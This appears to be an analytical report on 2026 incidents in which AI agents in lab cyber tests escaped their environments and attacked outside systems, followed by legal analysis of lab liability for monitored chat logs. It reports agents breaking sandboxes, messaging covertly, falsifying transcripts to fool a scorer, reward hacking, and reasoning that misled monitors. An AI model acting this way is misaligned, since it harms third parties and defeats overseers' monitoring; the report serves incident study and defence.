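OpenAI looks fastest in the Hugging Face case partly because the victim had already announced an attack. Its apparent speed also depends on the starting date, because on 26 May, 54 days before the July alert, agents in a separate OpenAI workload had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the later attack.

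### Alarms without a decision to stop

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before July. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a server that supplied software to the agents failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents were back on the internet.

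OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time, and it concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signals as warnings that the company "missed and failed to act on".

A test of hacking ability normally sets off security alarms, so responders can easily dismiss an alarm as part of the test. A lab can guard against this by listing beforehand the events, such as contact between agents that should be isolated, that will stop a test whatever the explanation. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

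Anthropic was less likely to be alerted to an incident. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about the attack.

### Containing a model as well as a server

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the known holes in the server but kept the research model in use. That model had trained during the weeks when agents could reach the message board, and its agents soon found another way to exchange messages. If a model has learned to get around a restriction, closing one route may only lead it to look for another.

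The second containment went much further. On 20 July responders stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down, and had locked away its weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff found another version still receiving a little traffic. A lab can avoid this kind of delay by keeping a list of where each version is running.

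Locking the model away also made it harder to study. METR could not question the research model that had driven the attack, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers couldn't either. Anthropic, by contrast, could rerun its models from chosen points in the incidents, and the results changed its conclusions. Labs should therefore plan to let investigators use a sealed copy of the model in an isolated environment.

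### Keeping logs that the agent cannot change

An agent with administrator access may be able to alter the evidence against it. OpenAI preserved the server's storage on 5 July, but it copied the later message board only on 20 July, the day after agents gained wide control of its infrastructure. METR saw agents try to delete messages but found no case of them succeeding. It could not rule out successful deletions, because its transcripts ended on 13 July.

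Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined recorded a different command from the one that had run. All the false entries it found were small experiments, though it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of the agents' tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the two organisations mean different logs.

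The transcripts that METR received gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so METR had to estimate those times. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. These difficulties suggest that a lab should arrange in advance to save each action, with its time, to storage that no agent can reach, and to record network traffic separately. Investigators could then compare what the agent appears to have done with the traffic that left the lab.

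It is unclear whether Anthropic had such network records. Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected them for the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to Casar's letter of 2 September, Anthropic did not address the question in its reply.

### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face knew a good deal about the attack before it learned who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach gives the exact total as 17,613, with the first on 9 July. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but didn't know that it came from the attack Hugging Face had announced.

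OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Such matches are much stronger evidence than similar timing or methods.

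An agent's chain of thought helps investigators reconstruct what it was trying to do, but they can't assume it is accurate. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that claim, which it had based only on what the model wrote, and blamed "biased reasoning" and recklessness instead.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was fake. The researchers used resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in the original transcript and changing the evidence it sees. If that belief had caused the attack, stronger signs that the internet was real should have made the model stop. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company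 was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. In most of the reruns using the same method, it kept attacking, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

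### Looking for the cause

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym, about 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. Checking that every task has a solution is therefore an easy precaution.

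OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers themselves, and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents' motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has them and is trying to deceive the scorer.

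Neither account yet explains why the agents were willing to attack an outsider. OpenAI searched its training records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they should have left alone. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. That fits the theory that training taught the behaviour, but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic tested the theory more directly by training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far. The experiment makes rewarded cheating a plausible cause, but the training was deliberately bad, and another AI model simulated all the systems under attack. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for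 what Mythos 5 did. It found examples of biased reasoning in the training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on.

### Searching the old logs

Anthropic found all four of its breaches by searching old transcripts. It began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, with the 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three breaches. Some readers have mistaken 141,006 for the number of times a model did reach the internet.

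Anthropic's first search was incomplete because the AI agents it relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and the missing set contained the January breach. A simple inventory might have prevented the mistake. If a lab lists every test it has commissioned, with the number of runs, it can check whether it has a transcript for each run.

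Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known breaches again and, according to Anthropic, no others as serious. Finding the known breaches is a useful check, but Anthropic designed the search with them in mind. The first scan could have missed an agent that damaged internal systems without leaving signs of internet access.

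OpenAI also searched millions of past training and test runs and found that agents had been improvising ways to communicate for some time. It is unknown whether this search uncovered the Medicare case.

Labs that share an evaluator have another reason to search. All four of Anthropic's breaches came from tests built by one evaluator, and the same error could affect that evaluator's other customers. A lab that finds such an error should ask the evaluator to warn the other customers, even before the lab knows whether those customers' models did any harm.

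### Telling the people affected

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published by iTnews, cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI noticed its agent's role only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's own dates support this, since it says it made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and went public on 21 July.

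Anthropic identified the first three victims on a Friday and wrote to them the following Monday. The two it could reach had not noticed the attacks and might never have changed their stolen passwords without the notice. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by the four breaches. Some laws set deadlines for such notices, but stolen passwords can still be used while a lab waits to send them.

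An agent may also harm people it did not target. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company until the company's scanner installed the model's package. Investigators therefore have to trace each stolen password and published file to its owner. Until then, the logs may contain working passwords and outsiders' personal data, so only the staff who need them should have access.

### What METR could see

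Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke to nine researchers. OpenAI chose the period to examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

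The choice of transcripts affected the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any outside investigator could use this check to find out whether a lab has handed over most of the evidence.

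Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, invented differences between two datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was judging. METR saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model for some of the reading would at least avoid having a model judge copies of itself.

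OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report except the general terms of the arrangement. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that it worried a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

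The largest gaps in METR's investigation come from its scope. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how far the breach extended. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned fixes either. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security firm retained by its outside lawyers, check key findings. But METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so its investigation can't confirm what OpenAI says about the missed warnings or the new monitoring.

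Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation by METR, which will have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and interviews with staff who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic found the fourth breach while preparing the transcripts, before the investigation began. According to The Decoder, METR has also called on labs to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

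### New monitors and a new threat model

In July OpenAI cut off most network access from the environment where the agents had run. In August it said it was extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which had concentrated on internal coding, to training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the team can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it should pause the work.

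OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is the company's own claim about a system it built after learning what the agents had done. The rule about pausing may matter more, because on 27 June the responders already knew that the activity was real and still let the test continue. The rule's effect will depend largely on which events OpenAI counts as serious enough, which it was still deciding in August.

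Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to verify before each test that the environment is sealed and to monitor every run. Instructions should now tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no access, because if that statement is false, the model has a reason to think that whatever it reaches is fake.

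When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, the live classifiers reliably caught the behaviour. But the offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. OpenAI's plan also relies partly on reading reasoning. In other Anthropic experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the output of single actions, without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. This suggests that a lab could have one monitor read the reasoning and another see only the actions and their results.

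Both companies say the safeguards on the products they sell would have blocked or flagged much of this behaviour. Rep. Casar's office objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check this while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now check the claim for one of the breaches.

The labs' threat models mostly began with a person who intends harm. They now also need to include an agent that meets an obstacle in a legitimate task and harms an outsider while trying to get around it. Anthropic has added a test in which an agent can solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the figures may not reflect how they would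 behave in a real one.

Sealing test environments deals with only part of this threat. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare agent came from a different company, but its task was only to look up spending on medicines. If an agent does something similar while working for a customer, the lab may no longer have the logs by the time it investigates. Every delay of known length in the table, except the one for Hugging Face, is longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API records.

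## What a lab becomes answerable for once it has looked

The logs a lab uses to learn what went wrong can also be used as evidence against it. If nobody at the lab has looked at them, an injured person has to argue that the lab should have known of the danger. Once a classifier has flagged a conversation or an employee has read it, the person can argue that the lab knew and did too little. By December 2026 plaintiffs had made both arguments against OpenAI, and no verdict had been reported on either.

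### How knowledge leads to liability

Most of the suits include a negligence claim. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Much depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm. Under a formula from a 1947 American case about a barge, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

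Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a harm worth $50 million. If the yearly chance of that harm is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and a company can reasonably go without the safeguard. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and going without it is unreasonable. A lab that has never studied its logs can claim that it believed the chance was one in 1,000, as long as a reasonable company would have believed the same. A lab loses that defence if its own analysis put the chance at one in ten.

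A negligence claim can rest on what a company knew (actual knowledge) or on what a court holds it should have known (constructive knowledge). Punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim, require more. In California the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a director, officer or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. An email in which an executive overrules the safety staff could therefore be strong evidence for a punitive claim, while an automated flag that no person has seen adds little.

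### The flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. The parents also allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it automatically blocked requests for song lyrics. They argue from this comparison that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, which bears on whether it took reasonable care.

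The complaint presents the scores as records that OpenAI made at the time, but the passage containing them does not explain how the lawyers obtained them. OpenAI lets developers use its moderation classifier, so the lawyers could have run the chats through it afterwards. If OpenAI stored the scores as Adam typed, they would be evidence of actual knowledge, though OpenAI might dispute that a company knows whatever its software records. If the lawyers produced them later, they would show only what OpenAI could have detected. The parents also concede that the classifier gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death. OpenAI can argue that it had no alert at the decisive moment, although the parents can point to months of earlier alerts.

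The parents also use OpenAI's published safety work against it. They say GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm tests made up of single questions, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which the parents treat as an admission. OpenAI published both findings after Adam's death, so they don't establish what it knew while he was alive. But a lab that improves its tests can, as here, supply evidence that its old ones were inadequate.

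According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, mainly on the ground that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on how ChatGPT should handle suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Complete records can therefore help the defence too, especially on causation.

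A lab can also learn about risks from complaints, without monitoring anyone. In another suit against OpenAI, Paul Hebert alleges that the company did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer (2026). If he is right, ignoring complaints could be as damaging to a lab as ignoring flags from its own monitoring.

### Two shootings

In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found that a user posed a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company kept quiet. OpenAI had banned the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eight months before she killed eight people in February 2026. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The September plaintiffs also allege that the global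 affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part.

Who made the decision matters a good deal under California's rule on punitive damages. According to *The chatbot killer* in the Financial Express, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees examined the messages, some wanted to alert the authorities, and the leadership decided against it. That report supports the claim that staff disagreed, but it contains no evidence of a public-relations motive.

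Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites reporting by the magazine Mother Jones that, when she used this account, ChatGPT advised her how to avoid another ban by presenting violence as fiction. The plaintiffs can argue that the first ban gave OpenAI a specific reason to watch for her return, an argument that a lab would not face if it had never noticed the first account.

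The family of Tiru Chabba, one of two men killed at Florida State University in April 2025, alleges that the accused gunman's chats with ChatGPT, taken together, "would have led any thinking human" to see that he was planning an imminent attack, according to WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026). This claim does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having read the chats. On the family's view, either ChatGPT failed to link the warning signs in them, or OpenAI never designed it to recognise the threat. OpenAI has answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026).

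OpenAI therefore faces the Tumbler Ridge suits because its staff read a conversation, and another group of suits because they apparently didn't read one. If both groups succeed, a lab could not avoid liability by ignoring its logs. If only the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs succeed, other labs will have a reason to review their logs less.

### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that it knowingly misled the public about ChatGPT's risks (Field, *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, 2026). They also claim that it created a public nuisance, and they want penalties, damages and changes to the product (Report.az, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in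 June.

These cases depend on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew, so internal figures could matter even more than in a negligence case. Suppose a lab advertises a product as safe for teenagers while its own classifier finds thousands of teenagers in crisis each week. The states could call the advertisement deceptive without linking it to a particular death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states suing OpenAI rely partly on whistleblowers and on the company's own disclosures about the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI had published its technical report on the attack less than two months earlier. The company responded to the suits by saying that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its safeguards, as quoted in Mint's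 *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The rulings so far concern procedure and secrecy. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) covers the order in *Raine*, and *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) covers the order on the Tumbler Ridge logs. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) covers the latest step in the Florida litigation.

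| Case | Rulings so far | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Judge coordinated it with 12 similar suits in January 2026 | Pending in San Francisco |
| Tumbler Ridge | Judge ordered most of the chat logs made public on 3 December 2026 | Unredacted complaints due on 8 December; no reported decision on OpenAI's request to have the first seven suits heard in British Columbia |
| Florida State | None reported | OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss the amended suits |
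| Eight states | None reported | Filed in October 2026 |

### When to tell the police

A reviewer who reads a user's detailed description of a school shooting may not be able to tell whether it is fiction. American law probably lets the lab pass the description to the police. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose, but it allows disclosure of messages to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception does not require a report. The Act defines governmental entities as American ones, so a lab that wants to warn the Canadian police may have to go through the FBI or rely on the user's consent to its terms.

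It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI invoked it to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her order doesn't settle the question, because she was deciding only whether to seal court papers. If other courts go further and rule that the Act doesn't apply, labs will not need the emergency exception, and they will find it harder to cite the Act as a reason for silence.

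The law on whether a lab must warn anyone begins with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the university, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court later declined to extend the duty to threats against the public at large, and the legislature limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

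American law does not usually oblige people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The duty in *Tarasoff* is an exception based on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT takes on a confidant's role and that OpenAI employs trained reviewers who can close an account. OpenAI can reply that none of its staff was treating the user and that no therapist has hundreds of millions of patients. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the Tumbler Ridge victims might fall outside the duty because, according to Mother Jones reporting cited by Global News, the conversations behind the June ban concerned a famous shopping mall, not the school.

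Monitoring could also create a duty by itself. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who undertakes to protect others must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if people rely on the protection. Running a classifier doesn't make a user more dangerous. But if a lab announces that it reviews threats and contacts the police, a school might rely on that and watch a troubled student less closely. A plaintiff would have to prove that the school did so.

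OpenAI used to set a high threshold for referring users to law enforcement. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* quotes its August 2025 statement that it might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not refer self-harm cases, citing users' privacy. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, investigators reportedly pressed for far more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees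 knew, he had not harmed anyone.

After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI adopted its more flexible criteria and says it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make about 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times the old number, if both figures count the same thing. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals stopped an attack and how many sent police to a harmless person's home. Its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic voluntarily reported two users to the police within six weeks in 2026 without having published a threshold for doing so.

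A simple calculation shows why staff disagree about the threshold. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone, q the chance that a report would stop the attack, V the harm of an attack, and C the harm of sending police to a harmless person. A report does more good than harm on average if

p × q × V > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that a police visit to someone who would never attack does a thousandth as much harm as an attack, and that reporting a real attacker prevents the attack one time in five. The lab should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.5%. Of every 200 people reported at that threshold, about 199 would never have attacked. If a police visit does ten times as much harm as assumed, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. No reviewer can judge such probabilities accurately from a chat, so two reasonable people can read the same conversation and disagree about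 whether to report it.

A false report can lead to a frightening police visit, and armed officers may injure someone. OpenAI cited the distress that an unannounced visit can cause a young person and their family. A malicious person could also write threats from a stolen account to send police to its owner. Many weak reports would take up police time and make each report less useful. The loss of privacy may also reduce safety, because people who fear the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and the lab then cannot direct them to help.

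Police may know relevant facts that a lab does not. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms, according to Financial Express. A report from OpenAI might have seemed much more serious to them than to OpenAI's reviewers. But the police already knew a good deal, so one more warning might not have prevented the attack. In doubtful cases, labs can take smaller steps, such as ending the conversation or notifying the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

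### What the other side can demand

During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. The New York Times used discovery in its copyright case against OpenAI to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic and consumer chats, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

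The plaintiffs then asked for a sample of older conversations. OpenAI had proposed 20 million but wanted to search them and hand over only the relevant ones. It argued that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would still leave about 2,000 that could be relevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The court considered that de-identification and limits on who could see the logs protected users well enough.

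That sample is 80 times as large as the ones in Anthropic's research pilot, and the newspaper's side received the conversations themselves instead of cluster descriptions. Even if a lab decides not to analyse its logs, someone else may. Other courts have ordered the release of individual users' chats. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who said he was threatening her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

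Routinely deleting records only partly protects a company. It must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. Users may also have their own copies. The Raines found their son's conversations by searching his devices after his death.

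### When lawyers run the investigation

A lab can use privilege to keep some of its findings out of discovery. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A plaintiff may not be able to obtain an engineer's memo to the company's lawyer, but can still demand the logs and question the engineer about them under oath.

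Capital One, an American bank, learned the limits of this protection after a hacker took data on about 100 million of its US customers and applicants in 2019. The bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and the bank later refused to give Mandiant's report to customers who had sued. In *In re Capital One* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered it to hand the report over. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar services, and it first paid for the investigation from a fee it had labeled a business-critical expense. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned a very similar report even if nobody had sued.

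Five years earlier, Target, an American retailer, had run two separate inquiries into its own data breach. One was for business purposes, to find out what had happened, and the other was to help its lawyers defend the company. A federal court in Minnesota let Target keep most of the disputed documents from the lawyers' inquiry private because the plaintiffs could learn the facts from the business one.

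The two cases suggest that a lab can't make its ordinary monitoring privileged by copying a lawyer into the emails. A lab has to find out why an agent broke out of a test to prevent another escape, whether or not anyone sues. A separate memo on how a jury might view the escape is much more likely to be privileged. Privilege may also protect CrowdStrike's unpublished work on the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's outside lawyers hired the firm, but it would not cover the agents' transcripts or OpenAI's published report.

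Secrecy also harms safety. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators, found that lawyers handling data breaches often tell investigators not to write down recommendations, and sometimes not to write a report at all. If an AI lab worked this way, its engineers would have no account of what to fix, its staff could not build test cases from the incident, and its risk reports could not cite the incident.

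*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a company records its incidents internally and its lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. An engineer could follow a rule such as "stop the test if isolated agents start exchanging messages", but couldn't judge whether it covers the next route the agents might find without knowing what they did with the messages. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, acknowledges that the arrangement requires careful institutional design.

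### Whether the law rewards not looking

Invented figures can illustrate the argument that monitoring may raise a lab's expected liability even when it prevents harm. In this example, a harm with damages of 1 will occur if the lab does not monitor, and a court would hold an unmonitored lab liable in 10% of such cases, so its expected liability is 0.10. Monitoring prevents 30% of the harms, but the records it creates double the chance of liability for the rest to 20%. The lab's expected liability is then 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14, which is 40% higher than without monitoring.

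In general, if monitoring prevents a share r of harms and changes the chance of liability from a to b, it reduces expected liability only if

(1 − r) × b < a

With these figures, monitoring would reduce the bill only if it prevented more than half the harms, or if the chance of liability, though higher, stayed below about 14%. The result changes considerably with the legal rule.

| Assumption | Expected liability without monitoring | Expected liability with monitoring |
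|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Courts more often fault a lab for not looking (15%) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge makes no difference (10% either way) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Knowledge also doubles the damages | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Constructive knowledge can produce the figures in the second row. If other labs routinely scan for threats and a scan is cheap, a court may well decide that a reasonable lab would have scanned too. The Chabba family's suit depends on this kind of argument. A lab that goes beyond common practice gains little from this rule at first, because courts will not usually blame its competitors for lacking a method that hardly any lab uses.

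Some claims require actual knowledge, but wilful blindness can substitute for it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A lab that cancels a study because the pilot found signs of serious harm could meet that test, but a lab that never thought of the study would not. The doctrine therefore gives a lab a reason to finish an investigation it has begun, though a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to begin.

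Strict product liability comes closest to the third row, because a company can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care and didn't know about the defect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. Under California law, that claim depends on whether the risk was known or knowable, so a lab gains little by not knowing what it could have found out. Monitoring records may still help a plaintiff prove that a design was defective, so assuming that knowledge makes no difference somewhat overstates the case for looking.

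Labs deny that this kind of liability applies to them. OpenAI argues in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, had made a similar argument in Florida after a teenager's suicide. In 2025 the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's defence that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parties later settled, so no appeal court ruled on either point. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to produce relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes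 that the product was defective.

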